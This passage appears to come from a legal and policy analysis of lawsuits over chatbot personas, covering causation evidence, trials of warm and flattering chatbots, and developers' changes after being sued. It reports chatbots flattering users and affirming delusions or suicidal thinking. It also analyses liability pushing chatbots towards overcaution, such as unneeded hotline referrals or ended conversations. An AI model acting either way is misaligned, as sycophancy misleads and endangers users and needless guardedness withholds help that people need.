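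Each side accuses the other of leaving things out. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

### Experiments on ordinary users

The transcripts cannot show how a different persona would have affected the same person, but randomised experiments can show how personas affect people on average, because they assign the personas at random.

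*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to use ordinary text, a voice with a professional manner or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

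After adjusting for time spent, users of the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and users of the professional voice scored 0.07 lower. Voice users were also very slightly less lonely, though these advantages faded with heavier use. OpenAI could cite these results as evidence that an engaging manner is harmless. But people talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, and if a persona does harm by keeping people talking, adjusting for time will hide some of that harm.

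Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialising less with other people. This finding favours plaintiffs, but the study did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, yet someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more for that reason. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

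*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison that a persona claim needs. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm, personal and eager for a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

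The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached. On scales of 0 to 100, their users scored 6 points higher than users of the colder versions for sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher for feeling understood, and nearly 3 for relying on the AI. They did not find their chatbots more helpful, and they enjoyed them less as the month went on. They rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, so a company could make a very warm chatbot less warm without making its users less attached.

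In the same trial, four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, which weakens the argument that comfort justifies a warm persona. But giving the model access to earlier chats had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, which makes it harder for plaintiffs to argue that memory is a large part of what draws users in.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models readily took the user's side. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models said on average that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed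 a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot.

| | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher with flattery | 25% higher with flattery |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower with flattery | 10% lower with flattery |

People still rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, and trusted the flattering model more. The effect in the live conversations is smaller, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but more relevant. Cheng and colleagues asked people right after one conversation what they were willing to do, and did not measure whether they later apologised.

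They also varied whether the answers to the imagined disputes sounded human or machine-like, and the effect of flattery persisted either way. This finding is more useful to someone who complains that ChatGPT agreed with everything he believed than to someone who complains only about its emoji and terms of affection.

These trials show that a chatbot's manner can affect attachment and judgement in ordinary adults, which makes the plaintiffs' theory more plausible. But none of them measured psychosis or suicide, and the effects they found were a few points on a questionnaire. A jury would still have to infer much more to conclude that a chatbot's personality caused a death.

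### A clinical case

Psychiatrists have described more serious harm, but in individual patients without a comparison group. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) reports the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot validated the idea and reassured her that she was not crazy. Her delusions cleared up after she went to hospital and took antipsychotic medication.

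She had also been taking a prescription stimulant and had gone without sleep, both of which can contribute to psychosis. When her delusions returned three months later, she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and continued to use chatbots intensively. Any of these could explain the relapse. An expert could reasonably say that the chatbot made her delusion worse, but would have trouble saying that she would have stayed well with a more sceptical one.

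### The arithmetic of very many users

Some users of any popular product will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to it. According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025 had the same risk, about 45,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The real figure depends on their ages and countries, but it is certainly large. Many of these people would have confided in ChatGPT, so a few dozen lawsuits with disturbing transcripts do not by themselves show that it raises the risk.

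They do not show that it is safe either. If it raised the risk by 1%, another 450 people would die each year.

Epidemiologists compare groups using the relative risk, or RR, which is the rate of injury among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. In the invented example that illustrated the risk-benefit test, the warm persona injured 5 users per million and the cooler one 2, so the relative risk is 5/2, or 2.5. Of the 5 injured people, 3 owe their injuries to the warmth. The chance that warmth caused the injury of any one of them, chosen at random, is therefore 3/5, or 60%. The general formula is:

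probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The probability of causation exceeds one half only when the relative risk is greater than 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case under California law about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Ninth Circuit required the plaintiffs to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The court accepted, however, that a smaller increase could be enough when combined with other evidence about the individual.

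The invented example gives quite different answers for adults and minors:

| Users (invented figures) | Injuries per million, warm persona | Injuries per million, cooler persona | Relative risk | Probability that warmth caused a given injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Adults | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Minors | 23 | 2 | 11.5 | 91% |

An injured adult would meet the threshold under the figure for everyone but not under the figure for adults. The lawyers would therefore argue about which group to put him in, and there are many possible groups, such as adults with bipolar disorder or adults who talk to the chatbot for three hours a day. A more specific group usually gives a better answer, but there is less data about it.

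The threshold can also leave widespread harm without a remedy. If a persona caused 450 extra deaths among 45,000, the relative risk would be 1.01, and the chance that it had caused any particular death would be only about 1%. With only statistical evidence, every family would lose, though a state suing under consumer protection law would not face this obstacle.

The formula works only if the persona caused the difference between the groups. People in distress may seek out affectionate chatbots, which would make the chatbots look dangerous even if they were harmless. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have pointed out that the formula can also understate causation, because it counts only extra cases. If a chatbot causes someone to become psychotic at 25 instead of 40, that person has been injured, but the total number of cases stays the same.

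Nobody appears to have published a relative risk of suicide or psychosis for any chatbot persona. An ordinary trial could not measure it. With rates of 5 and 2 per million, researchers would need about 6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and they could not ethically give people a persona they believed was dangerous. OpenAI's past updates may be the best substitute, because they changed the persona for vast numbers of people at known times. The company could compare how often users showed signs of crisis before and after each update, and plaintiffs can ask for any such comparison it has made. These comparisons would be less useful for deaths, which a company often cannot detect.

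### What chat logs can add

A chat log gives jurors a dated record of what the user said, what the chatbot answered and how the user responded. In most drug cases, the patient's body contains no such record of how the injury developed. With the log, jurors can find that the personality was much more or less likely to have caused a particular user's harm than the average would suggest.

The order of events is the most useful part of a chat log. The log may show that the user stated a delusion first and the chatbot went along with it, or that the chatbot introduced the idea and the user adopted it days later. It may show that a user planned to call a friend, then dropped the plan after an affectionate reply. It can also help the company by showing that the user was already planning the harmful act before the conversations became intimate.

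A chat log is more persuasive when something outside it matches. KQED describes repeated talk of "flourishing" in Mathias Habib's chats, and a message on the back of one of his paintings that the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of man. This is fairly good evidence that the conversations influenced his thinking, unless he brought the idea to ChatGPT himself. It is much weaker evidence that he would have lived if ChatGPT had talked about something else.

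Experts can also rerun a chatbot conversation from a particular message hundreds of times with a less flattering persona and count how often the answer changes, which they cannot do with a human friend. They would need the right version of the model, its system prompt and its stored memories, all of which OpenAI controls. If the alternative persona gave much the same answers, that would seriously weaken the persona claim. If it nearly always suggested calling someone, the plaintiff would have shown what a better chatbot would have said. She would still need witnesses who knew the user to persuade the jury that he would have listened.

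### The social media trials of 2026

Jurors have already faced a similar problem in the suits over social media. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 the Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The verdict came to $6 million. Meta had said before the trial that she faced serious difficulties well before she used social media. The jurors were evidently willing to find that the platforms were a substantial factor in her harm even though she had other troubles.

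The judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of addiction that the plaintiffs relied on. An appeals court would normally ask whether the jury had enough evidence to reach its conclusion, and would not decide that scientific question afresh.

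Jurors may also have been judging the company. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that they did not find Meta's chief executive credible. An executive's honesty is logically irrelevant to whether Instagram made one girl ill, but jurors who distrust a company may also distrust its explanation of her illness. OpenAI has reason to worry about this if Sam Altman testifies.

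One verdict is limited evidence, and the larger outcomes since then have been settlements, which do not establish what caused the harm. In August a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles case on 30 October, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

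The arguments before that second trial were largely about individual causation. A lawyer for two plaintiffs wanted to try their cases together, but a lawyer for Meta objected that the cases were "fundamentally different", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. In September the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports. Such evidence can reveal another cause of the harm, but it can also prejudice jurors against a family. The same dispute is likely in the ChatGPT cases, where much of the evidence about a user's home life will be in his own messages to the chatbot.

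## What developers changed after they were sued

No court is known to have ordered a company to change its chatbot's persona, but several companies have changed theirs since the first suits. The timing alone does not show that the suits were the reason, because journalists, regulators, legislators and users were also pressing the companies during the same months. A company facing trial has a motive not to say that a lawsuit prompted a change, because jurors could take it as an admission, while the lawyers who sued have a motive to claim credit.

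The evidence that lawsuits caused a change is strong if the change came within days of a suit, or if people inside the company connected the two. It is moderate if the suits were one of several pressures that fit the timing, and weak if something else explains the change better.

### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

In October 2024, as Megan Garcia's suit against it became public, Character Technologies announced changes to its models for minors, a revised reminder in every chat that the character was not a real person, and a notice after an hour of use. That December, days after two Texas families sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers with tighter limits on romantic content. The evidence that the lawsuits prompted these changes is strong, especially for those in October, when few regulators had taken an interest in companion apps. The company can't have built the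 teen model in the few days after the Texas suit, but it could have started work on it after Garcia's.

Character.AI went much further a year later. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with characters, and the ban took full effect on 25 November. The blog RoboRhythms interprets this as an attempt to prevent more cases like the one over Sewell Setzer's death, but offers no inside evidence. The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it in September, the same month that more families sued. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. The evidence that litigation led to the ban is therefore moderate.

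Kentucky did not sue until January 2026, too late for its suit to explain the ban. The state's Attorney General quoted Character Technologies' marketing, which described its characters as "good at pretending to be real". That month, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the families were promised anything about how the characters would behave.

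Adult users noticed a change in the characters too. In May 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that the company had replaced several models that users liked with a set called Pipsqueak 2. One user called the new model "lobotomized" and complained that it narrated the action but seldom joined the dialogue. RoboRhythms suggests that the company intended this, because a character that only narrates cannot create the kind of attachment at issue in Garcia's case.

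Cost-cutting is a simpler explanation than litigation for the blander characters. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, later told the bankruptcy court that it had cut costs by moving to cheaper processors and by post-training openly available models instead of developing its own. Cheaper models could easily have made the characters duller. The evidence that litigation did so is weak, although 404 Media blames regulation as well as cost for the wider changes to the app, which included new filters, age verification and many more advertisements.

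### Character.AI's bankruptcy and auction

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But when its lawyers wrote to the court, they listed high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

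The company's accounts support the lawyers' order. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) describes Adams's declaration, which gives the figures. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and another $19.7 million on staff. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even its best month would not have covered an average month of computing in 2026, before staff and legal costs.

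Koebler argues that other AI companies have similar costs and survive because they can raise more money or subsidise their chatbots with advertising revenue. If so, the suits may have done most of their damage by deterring investors, but nothing in the reported filings shows this. Adams said that legal costs contributed, so there is moderate evidence that litigation helped cause the bankruptcy, though it was probably not the main cause.

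Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney, which had earlier demanded that the company stop using Disney characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property.

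In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Character.AI announced that the service would continue and that users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The states' intervention is the most obvious reason for that exception.

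### OpenAI's limits for teenagers

The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and described its plans for the next 120 days. It added that the work was "already underway".

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, ChatGPT reduces sexual, romantic or violent role-play for the teenager. Only the parent can lift these limits. Parents can also turn off memory and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If the system detects signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team reviews the case and may contact the parents. These controls address several of the Raines' complaints, including memory and the failure to involve anyone else, but they do nothing about flattery and protect only teenagers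 whose parents set them up.

OpenAI set itself a deadline for the controls a week after the suit, which is strong evidence that litigation affected their timing but weaker evidence about who thought of them. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) credits experts, advocacy groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those two officials had unusual power over OpenAI because it needed their cooperation to restructure as a more conventional business. They wrote to the company on 5 September about deaths linked to chatbots, including that of a young Californian. The Raines' suit may therefore have affected OpenAI partly by giving regulators a case to cite.

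Age prediction took longer. OpenAI (2025) first described the plan on 16 September, the day Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate committee, and began introducing the system on 20 January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and how they use ChatGPT. Users classified as minors automatically get limits on romantic and other role-play, and adults can correct a mistake with a selfie (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).

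OpenAI also had a commercial reason to identify children. Profit's *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), a Reuters story, connects the launch to the company's preparations for adult content. California's companion chatbot law had taken effect less than three weeks before the launch. The evidence that litigation prompted OpenAI to introduce age prediction is moderate.

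### Retraining ChatGPT for people in distress

In late September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that switches models in the middle of a conversation. Responding to "strong reactions" from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system might send a message on a sensitive or emotional topic to a model better suited to it and then switch back (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user confiding in the affectionate GPT-4o could therefore get a reply from a cooler model without asking for one. OpenAI had announced this plan along with the parental controls, a week after the Raines sued, so the evidence that litigation prompted it is as strong as it is for the controls.

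On 3 October OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5. It published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI trained the model using detailed guides to good and bad replies, then compared it with earlier versions.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
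|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in unwanted replies in actual use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in unwanted replies to difficult cases, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated tests, August version and new version | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

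ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change considerably. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

OpenAI measured the improvements against its own definition of a good reply, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The reductions in actual use are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20 bad replies in 100 to 7, or from 2 to 0.7. The August model's low scores are less alarming than they look because OpenAI deliberately chose cases that were likely to produce bad answers.

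OpenAI also rewrote parts of its Model Spec to say more explicitly that ChatGPT should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress. In one sample conversation, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". In another, it tells a frightened user that no aircraft can insert thoughts into their mind, and suggests talking to a doctor or a friend. Both replies end with a question that invites another message, a practice that several plaintiffs have complained about.

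The evidence that litigation caused the retraining is moderate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) notes that when GPT‑5 launched in early August, before the Raines sued, the company had already reported that it was working on better tests for emotional distress. OpenAI had also withdrawn the sycophantic update of April 2025 before any of these families sued. The seven suits of 6 November, which include the first of these cases about delusions, came ten days after the addendum. Press coverage and the company's own research explain the work on delusions better than the suits do, though *Raine* may have sped it up.

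In mid-October, between the update and the report, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, and acknowledged that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI had now reduced the serious risks and would relax the restrictions in most cases. His post is unusually direct evidence that the company changed ChatGPT's manner deliberately and accepted some loss of appeal. Altman did not mention lawsuits, and his caution could have been about harm to users, liability for it or both. He was also responding to users who wanted the old ChatGPT back.

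### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o twice. It first did so in August 2025, when it replaced the model with GPT-5, but users objected so strongly that it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Neither decision could have been a response to *Raine*, which was filed later that month. But journalists were already investigating ChatGPT's behavior. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 published ChatGPT conversations, which found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims.

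In late October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. Three months later OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of demand for the model, because only paying users could select GPT-4o, and they had to reselect it for every new chat.

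A *Wall Street Journal* report republished by the Greek newspaper *To Vima* gives another reason. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI officials had described GPT-4o's potential for harm as hard to contain in internal meetings and preferred to move users to safer models. At least eight families and users had sued over GPT-4o by then, and the plaintiffs' lawyers credit their suits with pushing the company to act.

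This is the best evidence from inside OpenAI about any of its changes, but the officials reportedly talked about harm, not lawsuits. A company might remove a dangerous model even if nobody could sue. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep GPT-4o, since people involved in training it said staff credited the model with large increases in daily users. The evidence that litigation led to the removal is moderate, and stronger than the evidence that it led to the retraining.

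Many users were distressed by OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from its own app. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and that getting rid of it was "evil". More than 20,000 people signed petitions. Some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI kept the model available to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

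### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In the October 2025 post about relaxing restrictions, Altman also promised erotica for verified adults. OpenAI planned to offer it in December, then delayed it to early 2026. In March 2026 it put the plan on hold indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for OpenAI's decision, some of them from the *Financial Times*. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenarios involving illegal acts. The age prediction system misclassified about one user in ten in internal tests. Some investors thought the likely profit didn't justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation, and some employees doubted that the project fit the company's mission. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments, and one warned that ChatGPT could become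 a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. It also told TechSpot that it was concentrating on other products.

That same week, OpenAI listed the suits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. This shows that the company took the suits seriously, but not that they caused its decision. The evidence that they contributed is moderate, because the technical failures alone might have led to the same decision. The verdict against Meta and YouTube in *K.G.M.* cannot have contributed, since it came the day the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI's decision.

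### New rules for ChatGPT's character

OpenAI set its most detailed limits on persona in a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, launched on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The product also reminds them that ChatGPT is an AI and prompts them to take breaks.

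Many of these rules are closer to legislation than to the families' complaints. The reminders match California's companion chatbot law, and the limits on romance and dependence are close to Washington's. The rule about feelings addresses an objection Florida had raised two months earlier to ChatGPT's human-like language. A company that operates in every state could reasonably adopt the strictest rules everywhere. The evidence that private litigation caused these changes is therefore weak to moderate, and the evidence that new statutes did is better.

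Harrison Dupré (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had found that safeguards did not work as OpenAI promised. A year earlier, a director of the group had praised the parental controls as a good starting point.

In 2026, OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise signs of self-harm or violence scattered across many messages. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries, so the safeguard apparently did not make ChatGPT less pleasant. The summaries fit well with the private suits, which describe long conversations in which a user's condition worsened, and some of which concern violence against other people. But OpenAI had been working on long conversations since 2025, and the evidence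 that litigation prompted the change is moderate.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The change came within weeks of suits by nine states, but the evidence that litigation prompted it is weak, and a revision of this size probably took longer than that to prepare. Broader principles could make it harder for plaintiffs to show that a reply broke a written rule, but there is no sign that OpenAI chose them for this reason.

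### Meta and Anthropic

None of the suits over chatbot personas described so far is against Meta or Anthropic, so their actions give some idea of what developers do without such suits. In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal guidelines on romantic role-play with children. About two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romance, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers. The reaction from the press and politicians is enough to explain that change. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether. New Mexico's child-safety suit against the company was about to go to trial, so litigation may have influenced that decision.

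Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use Claude. Its *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) describes how it trains Claude to respond carefully to suicidal users, displays crisis resources when a conversation suggests they are needed, and has tested its models for sycophancy since 2022. OpenAI and Character.AI might have made some of the same changes without being sued, though perhaps not within a week or a month.

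## Whether liability improves or distorts alignment

Faster changes are worth having only if they make chatbots better for their users. Lawsuits could achieve this by making companies pay for harms they would otherwise ignore. They could also lead companies to avoid anything that might look bad in court, including the warmth that helps some users. This defensive design would resemble "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It makes a chatbot more guarded than is good for its users because this is safer for the company.

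### The case that liability improves chatbots

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that a company that has to pay for the harm its AI causes will keep adding precautions until the next one costs more than it saves. Regulators would have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, which experts disagree widely about, while courts can wait until somebody is hurt. The company also knows more about its model than a regulator does, so Weil would let it choose whether to retrain the model, test it longer or redesign it.

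Weil favours strict liability because courts tend to ask narrow questions in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether he should have taken a smaller car. A jury in a negligence case against OpenAI might similarly ask whether the company ran the usual tests, but not whether a general assistant should promise to be someone's friend "forever and always".

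Weil concedes that the market gives users some protection, because they can switch to a competitor. His argument is therefore strongest for third parties such as Suzanne Adams, who could not protect herself by switching. But flattery is an unusual danger because people like it, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and OpenAI's update of April 2025 both showed. Customers are unlikely to leave because of it, so liability may be more useful against flattery than Weil's general argument suggests.

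Liability also gives companies a stronger financial reason to test models before release. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process that April, and such a test looks cheap compared with dozens of lawsuits. Companies are already getting similar legal advice. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), from a law firm that defends companies, suggests warning users at moments of heightened risk and recording the reasons for safety decisions. It notes that usage limits and parental controls can both improve safety and help a company defend itself in court.

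Lawsuits can also make internal records public. OpenAI chose what to tell the public about the April update, but plaintiffs can demand the test results and emails behind it. If those records come out at trial, regulators and other developers can learn from them. A confidential settlement, like the one in *Garcia*, prevents much of this learning.

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms need different rules, including negligence, product liability and new legislation. A court that took this approach could treat a manipulative persona as a design defect and still judge a factual error under negligence.

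### A model of defensive design

The argument that liability distorts alignment starts with who can sue. If months of affectionate conversation with a chatbot end in a user's death, the family has the transcript as evidence and may have a claim. A user who confides in a chatbot, receives only a hotline number and closes the app has almost no claim, because companies seldom have a legal duty to help and it would be very hard to prove that a kinder answer would have changed anything.

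In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh predict that companies will respond to this imbalance by recommending the 988 crisis line even when the user has not mentioned suicide, or by ending the conversation. They argue that either response can make people feel ashamed and stop them from confiding. They also cite a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* adds that even specialists often cannot predict suicide, so a company cannot reliably limit its caution to the most dangerous conversations.

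Miers and Yeh overstate the law when they write that liability attaches to any conversation later linked to harm, because a plaintiff still has to prove a defect and causation. But a simple model with invented figures shows how a company could become too guarded even if it paid for only some of the harm.

Suppose a company can set how guarded its chatbot is, from 0 for the most affectionate and agreeable persona to 1 for the most reserved. Call this setting *g*. At 0, excessive warmth does $10 of harm per user each year. At 1, warmth does no harm, but coldness does $10 of harm to people who needed comfort or a frank conversation. Each harm grows faster as the chatbot nears the extreme that causes it:

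harm to users = 10(1 − *g*)² + 10*g*²

Users do best when *g* is 0.5, where the total harm is $5. But the company considers only its own costs. It pays a share *p* of the harm from warmth as damages. It also bears a share *q* of the harm from coldness, because some dissatisfied users leave. This lost revenue is its cost of taking care. The company therefore minimises:

company's cost = 10*p*(1 − *g*)² + 10*q*·*g*²

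The cheapest setting for the company is *g* = *p*/(*p* + *q*). It matches the best setting for users only when *p* and *q* are equal.

| Situation (invented figures) | *p* | *q* | Setting the company chooses | Harm per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% | 0 | $10.00 |
| Weak liability | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | $7.22 |
| Equal pressure from both sides | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | $5.00 |
| Full liability, and coldness loses many customers | 100% | 90% | 0.53 | $5.01 |
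| Strong liability, and coldness loses few customers | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | $8.20 |

In the fourth row the company is slightly too guarded, which costs each user a cent a year. In the last row the bias costs each user $3.20. Even then, users are better off than they would be without any liability, but weak liability would be better for them.

Better technology can reduce the bias. If the company learns to recognise who needs a guarded answer, so that full guardedness does only $1 of harm instead of $10, the harm per user in the last row falls from $8.20 to $0.98. That is only 7 cents more than the best achievable result. But the research would save the company only about 80 cents per user, while users would gain $7.22, so the company would turn down a project that cost $1 per user. Miers and Yeh are right that a company in this position invests too little in detection. Without liability, however,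 the company in the model would save nothing from the research and would have even less reason to pay for it.

In ordinary conversations, *q* is probably high. Altman loosened ChatGPT's restrictions in October 2025 partly because they had made it less enjoyable for many people, and *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models handle biology questions, notes that leading developers openly compete to refuse fewer legitimate requests. In a crisis, *q* is probably close to zero. If a suicidal person is given a hotline number and leaves, the company loses one user at most, while a death with a disturbing transcript could cost it millions of dollars. The bias towards guardedness is therefore likely to be largest in crises, where a good answer matters most, and negligible for ordinary requests such as help with a cover letter.

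The rules on causation create the opposite bias. They leave many small increases in risk without a remedy, so *p* can be close to zero for flattery, and the company then has little reason to make its chatbot less flattering. Both biases could affect the same chatbot, making it stiff when a user mentions suicide and too agreeable the rest of the time.

The risk-benefit test should limit the bias towards guardedness. If jurors weighed the benefits of warmth correctly, a company that chose 0.5 would owe nothing and would have no reason to make its chatbot more guarded. But jurors will hear at length about one person whom the chatbot allegedly harmed, and may hear about the people it comforted only as averages in an expert's testimony, so their mistakes are likely to favour guarded designs.

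### Research that helps the other side

A company that studies whether its chatbot harms people may be creating evidence against itself. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts have long allowed plaintiffs to use a company's safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew. Arnold & Porter warn that badly explained internal documents often make a company look more deserving of punishment than its design decisions do. In California, a plaintiff can win punitive damages by showing that a company consciously disregarded people's safety, as Michael Lines alleges OpenAI did. This is harder to show if the company never investigated the danger.

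Not knowing about a defect only partly protects a developer, because strict liability does not require knowledge and negligence covers what the developer should have known. *Operational Agency* compares AI safety logs to radios on tugboats. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a jury could find a developer negligent for not testing for sycophancy, even if its competitors did not test either.

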